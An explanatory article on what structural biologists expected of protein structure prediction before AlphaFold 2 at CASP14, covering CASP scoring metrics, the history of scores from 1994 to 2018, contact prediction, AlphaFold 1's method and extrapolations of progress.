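# What structural biologists expected of protein structure prediction before AlphaFold 2 at CASP14

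## Protein structure prediction and how CASP scores it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically dozens to hundreds of them, that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. That shape largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, called the sequence, quickly and cheaply from DNA. Experiments to find the structure, meaning the positions of the atoms in the folded chain, take far longer, so for half a century researchers have tried to compute it from the sequence. Since 1994 they have tested their methods every two years in a blind trial called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). At the fourteenth round, in November 2020, the organisers judged that AlphaFold 2, built by the London AI company DeepMind, had matched the accuracy of laboratory experiments on about two thirds of the test proteins.

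Most of the field had long accepted that a protein's sequence contains enough information to determine its structure. That left open when anyone would be able to predict the structure from the sequence, and how accurately. Understanding the answers people gave before 2020 requires some knowledge of what the field was measuring.

### How laboratories determine structures

Three laboratory methods supply nearly all known structures. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, record how it scatters X-rays, and fit an atomic model to the pattern. The detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (the timing of its peaks), so crystallographers often take starting phases from a similar structure, a step called molecular replacement.

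Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy works on proteins in solution. Its signals show which atoms lie close together, and researchers use these approximate distances to compute a set of shapes that fit them, usually about 20. According to Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2016) in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, NMR generally gives accurate structures for proteins of up to 15 or 20 kilodaltons, or roughly 140 to 180 amino acids. Cryo-electron microscopy suits large assemblies. Researchers freeze the protein in a thin film of ice, image many copies with electrons, combine the images into a density map, and build a model to fit the map.

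A published structure is therefore a model fitted to measurements, and it contains errors. These include radiation damage from the beam and changes in structural detail at very low temperatures, according to the crystallographer John Helliwell in *DeepMind and CASP14* (2020).

The main reasons to compute structures were that determining them by experiment was slow and expensive, and that most known proteins did not have one. According to DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020), the company's announcement of its CASP14 result, a single structure can take years of work on equipment costing millions of dollars. At the end of 2015, according to Moult and colleagues, the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, held about 106,000 structures, while 55 million sequences were known. That is fewer than one structure for every 500 sequences. Laboratories solved more structures every year, but the number of known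 sequences grew faster. By November 2020, according to DeepMind, there were 170,000 structures and 180 million sequences, or fewer than one structure for every 1,000 sequences.

### Predicting a structure and explaining how it folds

The biochemist Christian Anfinsen, who shared the 1972 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on the enzyme ribonuclease, held that a protein's sequence should fully determine its structure. This idea is the basis for hoping to predict structure from sequence. A few years before the prize, Cyrus Levinthal had estimated that a typical chain has some 10^300 possible conformations. Trying them all would take longer than the age of the universe, yet some proteins fold within milliseconds, so Levinthal inferred that the chain must follow a definite pathway.

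"The protein folding problem" has been used as a name for two different problems, predicting a protein's final structure and explaining how the chain reaches it. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, lists five problems that go by the name, from the structure of a single compact unit of a protein to the pathway by which the chain folds. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in their overview of CASP14, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that some researchers would accept a solution only if it also included the folding process and used no information from related proteins, since a folding chain has no access to its relatives' sequences. They reject Levinthal's inference, arguing that free energy falls steadily as a protein folds and so guides the chain without any special pathway. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough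 in protein structure prediction*, regard the demand for a prediction from one sequence alone as a matter of semantics, but agree that how a protein folds, how it moves and what it binds remained open questions.

CASP tests predictions of a protein's final structure, not of the pathway by which it folds. A scientist who said before 2020 that protein folding was far from solved may have meant the pathway, so the remark is weak evidence of what CASP scores they expected.

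### A round of CASP, step by step

Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP after a run of reported successes in the early 1990s that did not hold up in practice. Lupas and colleagues write that some of these successes may have been "postdiction", in which the predictors already knew the structure they claimed to predict. CASP prevented this by using proteins whose structures nobody outside the laboratory had seen.

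In CASP13, the 2018 round, the organisers first asked crystallographers, NMR spectroscopists and cryo-electron microscopy groups for proteins whose structures they expected to make public by mid-September. From 1 May, according to CASP's page for the round, the organisers released the sequences as targets. Automatic servers had 72 hours to return a model and human groups had three weeks. For example, CASP's target list shows that T0975, a protein of 343 amino acids, was released on 29 May, with a server deadline of 1 June and a human deadline of 19 June.

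The organisers published the server models soon after each server deadline, so human groups could study them before submitting their own, and some groups copied them. Lupas and colleagues found that, on one CASP14 target, 12 of the 20 best-ranked groups had submitted the coordinates of a single public server, a few with small adjustments. A round can therefore have fewer independent attempts than entrants.

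As the experimental structures arrived, the organisers divided them into domains, the compact units that make up larger proteins, and scored each unit separately. In CASP13, 80 targets became 111 such units. Independent assessors then compared models with experiment, knowing each group only by a number. CASP's rules barred assessors from competing in the category they judged. Scores became public just before a closing conference in December, where the assessors presented their findings and the groups with the most accurate or most interesting methods gave talks. Papers followed in a special issue of the journal *Proteins*. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) reports that CASP13 drew 98 groups from 21 countries and more than 57,000 predictions.

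CASP targets come from the proteins that laboratories happen to be working on and are willing to share, and the organisers look for hard ones, so they are not a random sample of natural proteins. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, judge that a newly solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. CASP scores therefore tend to understate how well a method would do on typical proteins.

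### Templates, alignments and positions that mutate together

A target's difficulty depends mainly on whether it has a relative of known structure. Related proteins keep much the same fold even after their sequences have diverged widely, so a predictor can use the relative's structure as a template and adjust it, which is called template-based modelling. When a sequence search finds no such relative, the target is classed as free modelling, historically the hardest class. The boundary between the two classes is blurred, and CASP has used intermediate classes for targets with only remote structural relatives.

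Related proteins are useful even when their structures are unknown. Researchers line up their sequences position by position in a sequence alignment and look for positions that have changed together over evolution. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, opposite charges stabilise the pair, while two positive charges would repel. Similarly, a large side chain may fit beside a small one, where two large ones would clash and two small ones would leave a hole. A mutation at one position therefore favours a compensating mutation at the other, and the two positions show a correlation across many relatives. This correlation suggests that the amino acids are in contact, which CASP defines as being within 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre) of each other, measured between particular carbon atoms. With enough correct contacts, a program can work out how the chain must fold.

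For years, contacts predicted from positions that vary together were mostly wrong, and Moult and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a statistical error. If position A touches B, and B touches C, then A and C will also vary together, although they may be far apart. Methods that examined one pair of positions at a time could not distinguish this indirect correlation from a real contact, and typically more than 80% of the contacts they predicted were false. From around 2010, several groups adopted methods from statistical physics that consider all pairs at once and separate direct from indirect correlations. These methods needed alignments of at least several hundred suitable sequences, so they did not work for proteins with few known relatives.

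### GDT_TS, GDT_HA and RMSD

CASP's main score, GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), compares the backbone of a model with the backbone of the experimental structure. It uses one atom per amino acid, the Cα, the backbone carbon to which the side chain attaches. A program lays the model over the experimental structure and finds the largest percentage of Cα atoms that it can bring within 1 Å of their true places, then does the same for 2, 4 and 8 Å. The score is the average of the four percentages:

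GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model has 40% of its Cα atoms within 1 Å of their experimental positions, 65% within 2 Å, 85% within 4 Å and 95% within 8 Å, its GDT_TS is the average of those four percentages, 71.25.

As models improved, assessors wanted a stricter measure for the better ones, so the 2006 round introduced GDT_HA (high accuracy), which halves the distance limits to 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If 15% of the atoms in the same model lie within 0.5 Å, its GDT_HA is (15 + 40 + 65 + 85) / 4, or 51.25. The two scores share three of their four terms, so GDT_HA is lower than GDT_TS by a quarter of the difference between P8 and P0.5, or 20 points here. Li, Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Estimation of Uncertainties in the Global Distance Test (GDT_TS) for CASP Models* (2016) that GDT_HA is generally 10 to 20 points below GDT_TS, so the same set of models can look much further from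 a solution when scored by GDT_HA.

Outside CASP, biologists more often use RMSD (root-mean-square deviation), the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms. Squaring gives large errors great weight. If a model of a 100-amino-acid protein puts 90 Cα atoms 1 Å from their true places and the other ten, in a loose tail, 20 Å away, the RMSD with the overlay held fixed is about 6.4 Å, which suggests a poor model, but the GDT_TS is 90. CASP preferred GDT_TS for this reason when most models had some badly wrong part. RMSD works well for very accurate models, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues, in the CASP14 overview, equate a GDT_TS of 90 with roughly 1.5 Å and 80 with about 2.5 Å. The conversion is loose, and DeepMind gave 1.6 Å for a median score of 92.4.

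The CASP13 overview by Kryshtafovych and colleagues offers a rule of thumb for interpreting the scores. A random model scores between 20 and 30, so a score of 25 is no better than chance. Above about 50, the model has the right fold, meaning the overall path of the chain is correct. Above about 75, many atomic details are right as well. At 90, the backbone is close to correct almost everywhere, but a model can score 90 with 30% of its Cα atoms more than 1 Å out, if 92% are within 2 Å, 98% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Any model with every Cα within 1 Å scores 100, so the scale doesn't measure improvements beyond that.

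### Where the 90 mark comes from

The use of 90 as the threshold for experimental accuracy has a short written history. On 30 November 2020, the day CASP14's results came out, DeepMind wrote that, according to Moult, a score of around 90 was "informally considered to be competitive with results obtained from experimental methods". The organisers used the same threshold that day in CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). They explained that the remaining differences above it are small and about the size expected from experimental errors and alternative low-energy shapes of the protein.

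Kryshtafovych and colleagues published the reasoning a year later, in the CASP14 overview. They plotted the best scores of each earlier round against target difficulty, and the trend lines reached about 90 for the easiest targets. They took 90 as roughly the highest score that experimental error allows. The argument is indirect, because the easiest targets have close templates and a plateau at 90 could equally mark the limit of template-based modelling. The CASP14 trend line also starts higher, at about 95.

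Li and colleagues had already measured this more directly by comparing structures of the same protein that laboratories had determined in different crystal forms. Even the least similar pair for each protein scored above 95, and most proteins averaged around 99. These scores set a demanding standard because the comparison used the highest-resolution structure available for each crystal form and left out segments that changed shape dramatically. NMR structures varied more, so a single threshold cannot fit every experimental method. For good crystal structures, 90 looks lenient.

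No earlier written statement of the 90 mark has been found, though the word "informally" suggests that the organisers may have used it in conversation before then. The rule of thumb in the 2019 overview stops at 75. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi (2018) wrote that the problem could be called solved "in terms of gross topology" at a mean of about 85, a lower standard than experimental accuracy. A forecaster who spoke of "solving" structure prediction in 2018 or 2019 had no agreed target score.

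Not everyone adopted 90 as the mark of experimental accuracy afterwards, either. AlQuraishi put it above 95, as did Lupas and colleagues, who had served as CASP14 assessors. Helliwell wanted the claim of experimental accuracy checked case by case and atom by atom. One contributor to the thread *alpha-Fold 2?*, on a mailing list for users of the crystallography software Phenix, thought "nearly on par" was a fairer description. On another crystallographers' list, Ian Tickle complained of "a little bit of press-release hype", and a contributor signing as Tristan pointed out that at this level of accuracy a prediction may be right where the experiment is wrong.

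Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues found in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (2025) that the share of proteins modelled to within 1 Å did not rise over the three rounds from 2020 to 2024. This gives the organisers some support, because the share would level off if agreement had reached the experimental limit, but it would also level off if the methods had stopped improving.

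### Structure predictors and experimentalists

Structure predictors compute structures, enter CASP and follow its scores closely. Experimentalists determine structures in the laboratory, and some of them supply CASP's targets. Predictors could count a correct fold as a success. In Helliwell's view, function depends on the detailed structure rather than the fold, and an experimentalist also needs to know where metals and drug molecules bind. AlQuraishi, a predictor, conceded part of this in 2018, noting that GDT_TS and GDT_HA both average over the whole chain and can hide an error at the site where a protein does its chemistry.

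Predictors and experimentalists also had different stakes. AlQuraishi described predictors as people who had bet their careers on "trying to obsolete crystallographers". In ALS-ENABLE's *Report from CASP13*, a team that runs X-ray beamlines for structure determination wrote that it was impressed and hoped its beamlines would not go out of business any time soon. Experimentalists had seldom needed to worry. By CASP's own account, models from the early rounds helped to solve an experimental structure only in exceptional cases. One was a CASP11 target, for which a model with a GDT_TS of 62.8 was good enough for molecular replacement.

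The groups overlap. Members of the beamline team had attended CASP conferences for years, and Randy Read, a crystallographer at Cambridge, assessed both high-accuracy models and refinement (the improvement of approximate models) at CASP13.

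## The record of scores from 1994 to 2018

CASP ran 13 rounds from 1994 to 2018. Accuracy rose quickly until about 2002, barely changed for the next ten years, and then rose again, slightly in 2014 and steeply in 2016 and 2018. A straight-line forecast would put the hardest targets at a GDT_TS of 90 as early as 2022 or not until the next century, depending on which rounds it was based on.

### Fast early gains and ten flat years

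The highest median score over all targets was 47 at CASP1 in 1994, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. It rose to around 60 by CASP5 in 2002 and stayed near that level until 2018.

These medians include targets with templates, where much of the early progress took place. In the organisers' overview of CASP12 (2018), Moult, Kryshtafovych and colleagues credit that progress to better alignments, the use of several templates for one target, and better modelling of the parts that no template covered. Template-based modelling then slowed as well, but according to CASP, the backbones of template-based models improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the ten years before.

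Scores in free modelling started lower. According to CASP, the first reasonably accurate model of a protein without a template was probably made at CASP4, in 2000. The most successful programs of that time assembled the chain from short fragments of known structures, and they worked mainly for proteins of up to about 120 amino acids. Longer chains have far more possible arrangements, and programs could search only a tiny share of them. Some individual models scored well, such as one that reached 75 at CASP7 in 2006. But until 2016, according to the CASP12 overview, free-modelling targets longer than 100 amino acids almost never received a model scoring above 50, the level that usually indicates a correct fold.

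In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi plotted the mean free-modelling scores of the top two groups in each round. The curve was flat for roughly ten years before CASP10 in 2012.

Average free-modelling scores may have stayed flat partly because of how CASP defines the class, which covers targets without a usable template. As laboratories solved more structures, fewer targets qualified. *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* reports 26 free-modelling targets out of 147 at CASP9, in 2010, and 15 out of 126 at CASP10. A protein that counted as free modelling in 2000 might have had a usable template by 2010, which would have moved it to the easier category. Methods could therefore have improved somewhat while the average score stayed the same.

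### Whether the targets had become easier

The organisers knew that scores from different rounds were not directly comparable, so they rated each target's difficulty by how closely its sequence and structure resembled those of the nearest protein of known structure, and then compared rounds at equal difficulty. For CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues also found that the average difficulty of the free-modelling targets had changed very little over the latest three rounds. The CASP12 and CASP13 targets were also, on average, almost equally similar to known structures. The large rise in scores in 2018 therefore did not come from easier targets, at least by this measure.

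The organisers acknowledged in the CASP12 overview that the difficulty measure accounts for a target's closest known relative but not for the number of related sequences, which contact prediction depends on. Genome sequencing kept enlarging the databases, so a target with the same difficulty rating could be easier to predict in 2018 than in 2012. Some of the gain after 2012 was therefore due to more data. *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* (2019), the independent assessment of that round's hard targets, proposed rethinking the difficulty scale, probably basing it on how well contacts and distances could be predicted.

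### Contact prediction rises from 20% to 70%

CASP has scored contact prediction since 1996. Assessors count only pairs of amino acids at least 24 positions apart in the chain, because these reveal most about the fold. From these pairs, they take the contacts each group is most confident about, one for every five amino acids in the protein. Precision is the share of these predictions that are correct. A protein of 150 amino acids has 30 scored predictions, so a precision of 20% means six correct contacts, 47% means 14, and 70% means 21.

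For many years the best groups in contact prediction scored 20% or a little more. *Assessment of contact predictions in CASP12* (Schaarschmidt, Monastyrskyy and colleagues, 2018) puts the best average on free-modelling targets at 21% to 22% in CASP10, 27% in CASP11 and 47% in CASP12. The best average reached 70% at CASP13.

The statistical methods that separate direct from indirect correlations made no visible difference at CASP10. At CASP11, in 2014, one program, MetaPSICOV from David Jones's group at University College London, clearly beat the previous round's best. The effect on finished structures was small, which AlQuraishi attributes to a shortage of known relatives for most free-modelling targets that year. At CASP12, in 2016, 26 groups beat the best CASP11 result.

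Accounts differ on why precision nearly doubled at CASP12. The CASP13 overview attributes the gain mainly to the statistical treatment of indirect correlations. Schaarschmidt and colleagues also credit larger sequence databases and the combination of these statistics with machine learning, including deep neural networks. Their top-ranked program, RaptorX-Contact, already used a very deep network. Because the causes overlapped, how much each contributed can't be determined from CASP12 scores alone. Buchan and Jones (2017) reported a mean precision of 43% in *Improved protein contact predictions with the MetaPSICOV2 server in CASP12*, but added that limitations in the assessment may have made their method look better than it was.

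The cause of the rise to 70% at CASP13 is clearer. The organisers attribute it to deep networks, which several groups now used effectively. These networks treat contact prediction much like image recognition. A protein of length L has an L by L grid of amino-acid pairs. Each cell is either a contact or not, like a black or white pixel. The network learns from thousands of known structures to turn evolutionary correlations and related data into such a grid. Earlier statistical methods estimated how strongly each pair was coupled, but did not use the patterns found in real contact maps. A network can learn, for example, that two neighbouring strands of a protein sheet produce a line of contacts rather than isolated ones, and use the surrounding cells to correct an uncertain prediction.

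Deep networks also needed fewer related sequences. In CASP13, every free-modelling target with at least one effectively distinct sequence per amino acid had a model scoring above 50, and most targets with only one for every ten amino acids did too.

Precision on the most confident predictions can give too favourable a picture, because these cover only a small part of all contacts. At CASP12, even the best of these short lists recovered only 3% to 15% of a target's true contacts. *Assessing the accuracy of contact predictions in CASP13* (2019) scored a longer list, with one prediction per amino acid, using a measure that combines precision with the share of true contacts found. The score was about 24%, in the same round that produced the 70% figure.

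Accurate contact predictions did not guarantee a good structure. Schaarschmidt and colleagues took 14 free-modelling targets and built 2.63 million models with Rosetta, a widely used folding program, with and without the contact predictions that groups had submitted. For one target, the best score rose from 35 to 52 because the contacts corrected the positions of three helices. For another, some contact lists with nearly perfect precision brought no improvement. Half of the 14 targets still had only poor models.

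Results across CASP12 were much better than in earlier rounds. At CASP11, the new contact methods had produced accurate models for only two relatively large proteins without templates. At CASP12, half of the 32 free-modelling targets longer than 100 amino acids had a model that scored above 50.

### How AlphaFold 1 worked

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018, under the group name A7D. Its system, AlphaFold 1, followed the approach academic groups had developed, but it predicted distances rather than contacts and used them differently. AlQuraishi described the method from DeepMind's presentations at the conference.

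The system began with a sequence alignment of the target and its relatives. From the alignment, a deep network predicted how far apart every pair of amino acids in the target was, which meant 11,175 pairs for a protein of 150 amino acids. It gave each pair a probability for each of a series of distance ranges. For example, it might give a 60% chance that two amino acids lay 8 to 10 Å apart, a 25% chance of 10 to 12 Å, and small chances for the other ranges. A contact prediction would give only one number for each pair, the chance that the distance was below 8 Å.

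AlphaFold 1 then converted the probabilities into an energy function, which is low when a structure agrees with the predictions. In simplified form, the term for amino acids i and j at distance d is

E_ij(d) = −ln [P_ij(d) / R_ij(d)]

Here P is the network's probability for that distance, and R is a reference probability that reflects how common the distance is in proteins generally. If P is 0.40 and R is 0.05, the term is −ln 8, or about −2.1, which favours that distance. If P is 0.01 and R is 0.10, the term is about +2.3, which penalises it. The reference prevents the system from treating a distance as informative merely because it is common. AlQuraishi reported that this correction had a large effect.

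The system combined the terms for all pairs into a continuous function of the structure and added a more conventional energy term from physics. It then used gradient descent, repeatedly calculating and making the small changes to the chain that would lower the energy most, until the energy stopped falling.

Gradient descent usually fails on protein energy functions because they have many shallow dips where it gets stuck. Predictors had therefore relied on programs that sample huge numbers of alternative shapes. AlphaFold 1 used a different function for each protein and its relatives, smooth enough for gradient descent to reach a good structure directly. DeepMind had started with more complicated methods, including assembling fragments, but switched to gradient descent about halfway through CASP13 after finding that it did not need them.

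Other groups had parts of the same solution. Jinbo Xu, whose group had pioneered deep networks for contact prediction, posted a preprint on predicting distances a few weeks before the CASP13 results came out. Xu's program predicted a distribution of distances for each pair of residues but kept only the most likely one. Yang Zhang's group still predicted contacts, but had a sophisticated folding program, I-TASSER, which could also use templates. AlQuraishi thought the field might have combined the two approaches by CASP14 even without AlphaFold 1. He guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's improvement came from its ideas and half from the engineering of its network.

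### AlphaFold 1's result and its lead

AlphaFold 1 had the most accurate results overall at CASP13 in 2018. To judge the size of the advance, AlQuraishi compared it with the average gain in mean free-modelling GDT_TS per two-year round from CASP10 to CASP12. AlphaFold 1 improved on the previous best by about 1.8 times that average, and the runner-up, an automatic server from the Zhang group, improved on it by almost exactly the average. AlphaFold 1's lead was therefore about 0.8 of an average gain, an unusually wide margin for CASP. The Zhang group was not far behind when template-based targets were included.

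AlQuraishi advised readers to treat these ratios with great caution, because the baseline covers only a few rounds and target difficulty varies. The organisers' data support the broader point that groups other than DeepMind also improved. The average score of the six best groups on each target also rose sharply, though less than the scores of the best models.

The organisers' trend line for 2018 puts the best models above 60 even on the most difficult targets, where earlier lines had dropped steeply. According to *A further leap of improvement*, every hard target had at least one model with roughly the right overall shape, probably for the first time. Abriata and Dal Peraro, who assessed the hard targets, called CASP12 and CASP13 "2 consecutive huge transformations" in their conference slides, *Assessment of FM and FM/TBM modeling in CASP13*. High accuracy was still rare, and only a few small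 hard targets had models scoring above 80 at CASP13, according to *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (Kinch, Pei and colleagues, 2021).

### Free-modelling scores by round

The familiar chart of free-modelling scores comes from DeepMind, which published it with the CASP14 results in 2020. AI Index adapted it for the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*, and Our World in Data took its series from AI Index, so the three versions count as one source. For each round, the chart shows the best team's median score, using the best of the five models that a team could submit per target. AI Index's version prints no values, but 58 is a fair reading of the 2018 bar. AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020) puts the score at around 40 in 2016 and just under 60 in 2018. For 2006, *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map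 protein-protein interactions*, a biochemistry paper that mentions CASP in passing, gives about 35.

CASP's own figures are means, and they are higher than the chart's, at 52.9 in 2016 and 65.7 in 2018. They use the best model from any group for each target, while the chart follows one team across all targets. Kinch and colleagues cite a slightly lower figure of 62 for the top CASP13 models. The official figures also show a large rise in 2018, but of about 13 points rather than 18.

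Each score is based on a small number of free-modelling targets. *A conformation ensemble approach to protein residue-residue contact* lists only 12 for CASP8. The table gives the number of domains where the sources count domains.

| Round | Free-modelling targets | Best contact precision | Best team, median GDT_TS | Best model from any group, mean GDT_TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP7 (2006) | – | about 20% | about 35 | – |
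| CASP8 (2008) | 12 | about 20% | – | – |
| CASP9 (2010) | 26 | about 20% | – | – |
| CASP10 (2012) | 15 | 21–22% | – | – |
| CASP11 (2014) | 45 | 27% | – | – |
| CASP12 (2016) | 38 | 47% | about 40 | 52.9 |
| CASP13 (2018) | 32 | 70% | about 58 | 65.7 |

With so few targets, chance can noticeably shift the mean score. If scores on individual targets had a standard deviation of 20 points, for example, the mean of 15 targets would have a standard error of about 5 points, and the difference between two such means would have a standard error of about 7. Progress of a few points per round could therefore have gone unnoticed during the flat years. The rise of 12.8 points from CASP12 to CASP13 is less likely to be due to chance, since the standard error of that difference would be just under 5.

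### Three extrapolations to 90

At the end of 2018, a forecaster could have extended the scores in at least three ways. The three lines below start from the best team's 2018 median of 58 and show when the median would reach 90, the mark that the organisers later used for experimental accuracy.

The long-run line rises 3.8 points per round, based on the 23-point rise over six rounds from 35 in 2006 to 58 in 2018. The CASP10 to CASP12 line rises about 10 points per round, which is AlphaFold 1's gain of 18 points divided by AlQuraishi's ratio of 1.8. This figure is approximate because the ratio comes from means and the 18 points from medians. The steepest line rises 18 points per round, the same as the latest jump.

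| Line | Points per round | Expected score in 2020 | First round at 90 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long run, 2006 to 2018 | 3.8 | 62 | 2036 |
| CASP10 to CASP12 | 10 | 68 | 2026 |
| Latest jump, CASP12 to CASP13 | 18 | 76 | 2022 |

The long-run line is less well supported than its 12-year span suggests, because 18 of its 23 points came in the last round. Before AlphaFold 1, the median rose from 35 to 40 in ten years, a rate of one point per round that would have brought it to 90 in 2116.

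The line from CASP10 to CASP12 is based on three rounds, and most of its slope seems to come from the step between CASP11 and CASP12. AlQuraishi judged the gain in that step to be about as large as AlphaFold 1's. If so, it was 1.8 times the average gain of the two steps, and the gain from CASP10 to CASP11 was only 0.2 times that average.

The same remark makes the steepest line more plausible than a single jump would, because if the gains of 2016 and 2018 were about equal, the field had moved at this pace for two rounds running. The organisers called the improvement in free modelling dramatic in their CASP12 overview, but their CASP13 overview could leave a different impression. It said that most recent rounds before 2018 had shown "very limited overall improvement" in backbone accuracy. AlQuraishi also saw a reason to doubt that the latest jump would repeat, since some of it came from the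 arrival of an exceptionally strong engineering team, which could happen only once.

Extrapolating in a straight line also means assuming that each point on the scale is equally hard to gain. A model can score 76 with very few of its Cα atoms within 1 Å of their true positions, provided nearly all are within 2 Å, but to score 94 it needs at least 76% of them within 1 Å. The steps from 58 to 76 and from 76 to 94 are equal on the chart, but the second requires a precision that free modelling had hardly ever achieved. AlQuraishi found that the trend on the stricter GDT_HA still looked good but was much further from a solution.

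The history of the field is another reason to distrust straight-line extrapolation from past scores. CASP's *Advancing solutions to the Protein Folding Problem*, a set of slides for the CASP14 conference, describes progress as "punctuated equilibrium", a term from evolutionary biology for long quiet periods broken by bursts of change. The slide lists the methods behind it, from better sequence searches and fragments to contacts and deep learning. If progress depends on when the next such method appears, past scores are little help in predicting when that will happen.

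AlphaFold 2's median score on free-modelling targets in 2020 was 87.0, according to DeepMind. The chart uses the same statistic, so the scores can be compared directly. AlphaFold 2's score was 11 points above the steepest line and 25 above the long-run line. The steepest line would have reached 87 in 2022, the CASP10 to CASP12 line in 2024 and the long-run line in 2034.

The gap is smaller when means are compared. Another 12.8-point rise from CASP's 2018 figure would have given 78.5 in 2020, about 6 points below the mean of 84.6 that Kinch and colleagues report for AlphaFold 2. The comparison is imperfect because the AlphaFold 2 figure covers one group's first-choice models rather than the best model from any group, and includes 15 borderline targets that were somewhat easier than true free-modelling targets. By either statistic, AlphaFold 2's gain over the 2018 best was about one and a half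 times the jump that astonished the field at CASP13. The best first-choice models from all other groups averaged 66.5, against 62 for the top CASP13 models, a rise close to the long-run rate.

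## What reviews and research programmes assumed before 2018

Past scores did not show when predictions would reach experimental accuracy. Reviews from before 2018 add little, because the reviewers seldom discussed timing. Most thought that structure prediction was going well, by which they meant that it could produce roughly correct models of small proteins. The next goal they set was an error below 3 Å, which is still well short of experimental accuracy. Research programmes of the period assumed that atomic accuracy would require physics, extra laboratory data or both.

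### Early claims that the problem was solved

Well before AlphaFold 2, researchers had called the protein folding problem solved. Fried and Booth (2022), in *Biophysics of co-translational protein folding*, date one such claim to 2005, by which time the field had accepted a theory of how small proteins fold. That claim was about the folding process, so it implied nothing about CASP scores.

Two years later, the biophysicist Ken Dill and four co-authors raised the question of timing in the title of their paper, *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2007). They divided the problem into three questions: how a sequence encodes a structure, how a chain can fold so quickly, and how to compute the structure from the sequence. In the abstract they reported progress on all three but gave no date. They judged that prediction had become "quite good", but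 gave no figure for this.

A later and longer review, *The Protein Folding Problem* (Dill, Ozkan and colleagues, 2008), kept the same three questions and concluded that folding no longer looked like an "insurmountable grand challenge". It gave a different reason for each question. Researchers could now design new proteins that folded as intended. There was a testable hypothesis for the speed of folding, that short stretches of the chain find stable shapes first and then assemble. And programs often predicted the structures of small proteins well. Dill and his co-authors compared this last success with the state of the field thirty years earlier, when prediction had seemed impossible, and by that standard a model with the right fold was a great success even if some details were wrong.

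In August 2008 *Science* ran a report headlined "Problem Solved* (*sort of)". *Predicting protein shape*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco, lists Dill and Andrej Sali, who works on modelling proteins from templates, among the scientists who commented. The notice describes the report as being about protein folding research and mentions the diseases that misfolded proteins cause, which suggests that the report covered more than the accuracy of predicted structures. The headline is therefore poor evidence that anyone expected predictions to reach experimental accuracy soon.

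Four years later, in *The Protein-Folding Problem, 50 Years On*, Dill and MacCallum (2012) cited the *Science* report and wrote that it was no longer useful to ask its question, whether folding was solved. Folding had become a whole field of research, they wrote, in which old puzzles kept leading to new ones.

### How accurate reviewers wanted models to be

The reviewers were more cautious about accuracy. In 2008, Dill and colleagues reported that software often predicted small, single-domain proteins to within about 2 to 6 Å. They listed five remaining challenges. One was to bring errors routinely below 3 Å, particularly for large proteins, new folds, proteins rich in β-sheets and proteins without close relatives of known structure. The others were to improve template-based models beyond the best template, and to handle large multidomain proteins, membrane proteins and interactions between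 proteins.

The 3 Å goal was modest compared with what AlphaFold 2 achieved in 2020. A linear extrapolation of the CASP organisers' rough conversion puts 3 Å at a GDT_TS of about 75, while AlphaFold 2's median on free-modelling targets was 87. A researcher could therefore have expected the field to meet the goal by 2020 and still have been astonished by AlphaFold 2.

Dill and MacCallum set a higher standard in 2012. They considered a model accurate enough to explain how a protein works, or to start a drug-discovery programme, if it scored at least 85 (roughly 2 Å by the same conversion). At CASP9, in 2010, the best predictions reached that level for about 10% of targets. They wrote that predicting the other 90% as accurately "remains a challenge". Their list of nine unsolved problems included consistent prediction at high accuracy, drug binding, folding routes and the behaviour of proteins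 that have no fixed structure. They saw promise in new methods for predicting contacts and finding remote relatives, but did not say how much these would improve accuracy or when.

CASP's organisers expected models to match experimental accuracy in one situation, when the target had a very close template. They created a high-accuracy category for such targets at CASP7 in 2006. In their overview of that round, Moult and colleagues wrote that these models should be "competitive with experimental structures". Proteins without any detectable relative of known structure only rarely received a high-quality model. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy without needing a close template.

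Even with templates, that hope proved too high for most targets. CASP stated, in a text on assessing high-accuracy models at CASP13, that models were seldom as accurate as experimental structures and that this mattered more for some uses than others. Designing a drug takes very high accuracy, while choosing which parts of a protein might provoke an immune response may take very little. A biologist choosing those parts could therefore have considered structure prediction a success years before a drug designer would.

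### Few dates and few voices

Crow came closest to giving a date, reporting in *Go with the fold*, an undated *Chemistry World* feature, that some researchers thought prediction could be solved "pretty soon". Crow traced the change of mood to CASP11 in 2014, when David Baker's group at the University of Washington was starting to get its predictions "almost right". The article probably predates AlphaFold 1, since a later writer would have been more likely to start with DeepMind. It is an early sign of optimism about timing, but it doesn't specify what accuracy would count as "solved" either.

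Crow also wrote that the community had been on the brink of abandoning CASP before 2014. The organisers' printed overviews from a few years earlier contain no sign of this. Moult and colleagues found no detectable progress in model quality at CASP8 but still announced the next round. Leaders of the field may have had doubts that they did not publish. In DeepMind's announcement of the CASP14 result, Moult recalled "wondering if we'd ever get there". However, he said this on the day of the success, when earlier doubts made a better story, and he did not say when he had felt them.

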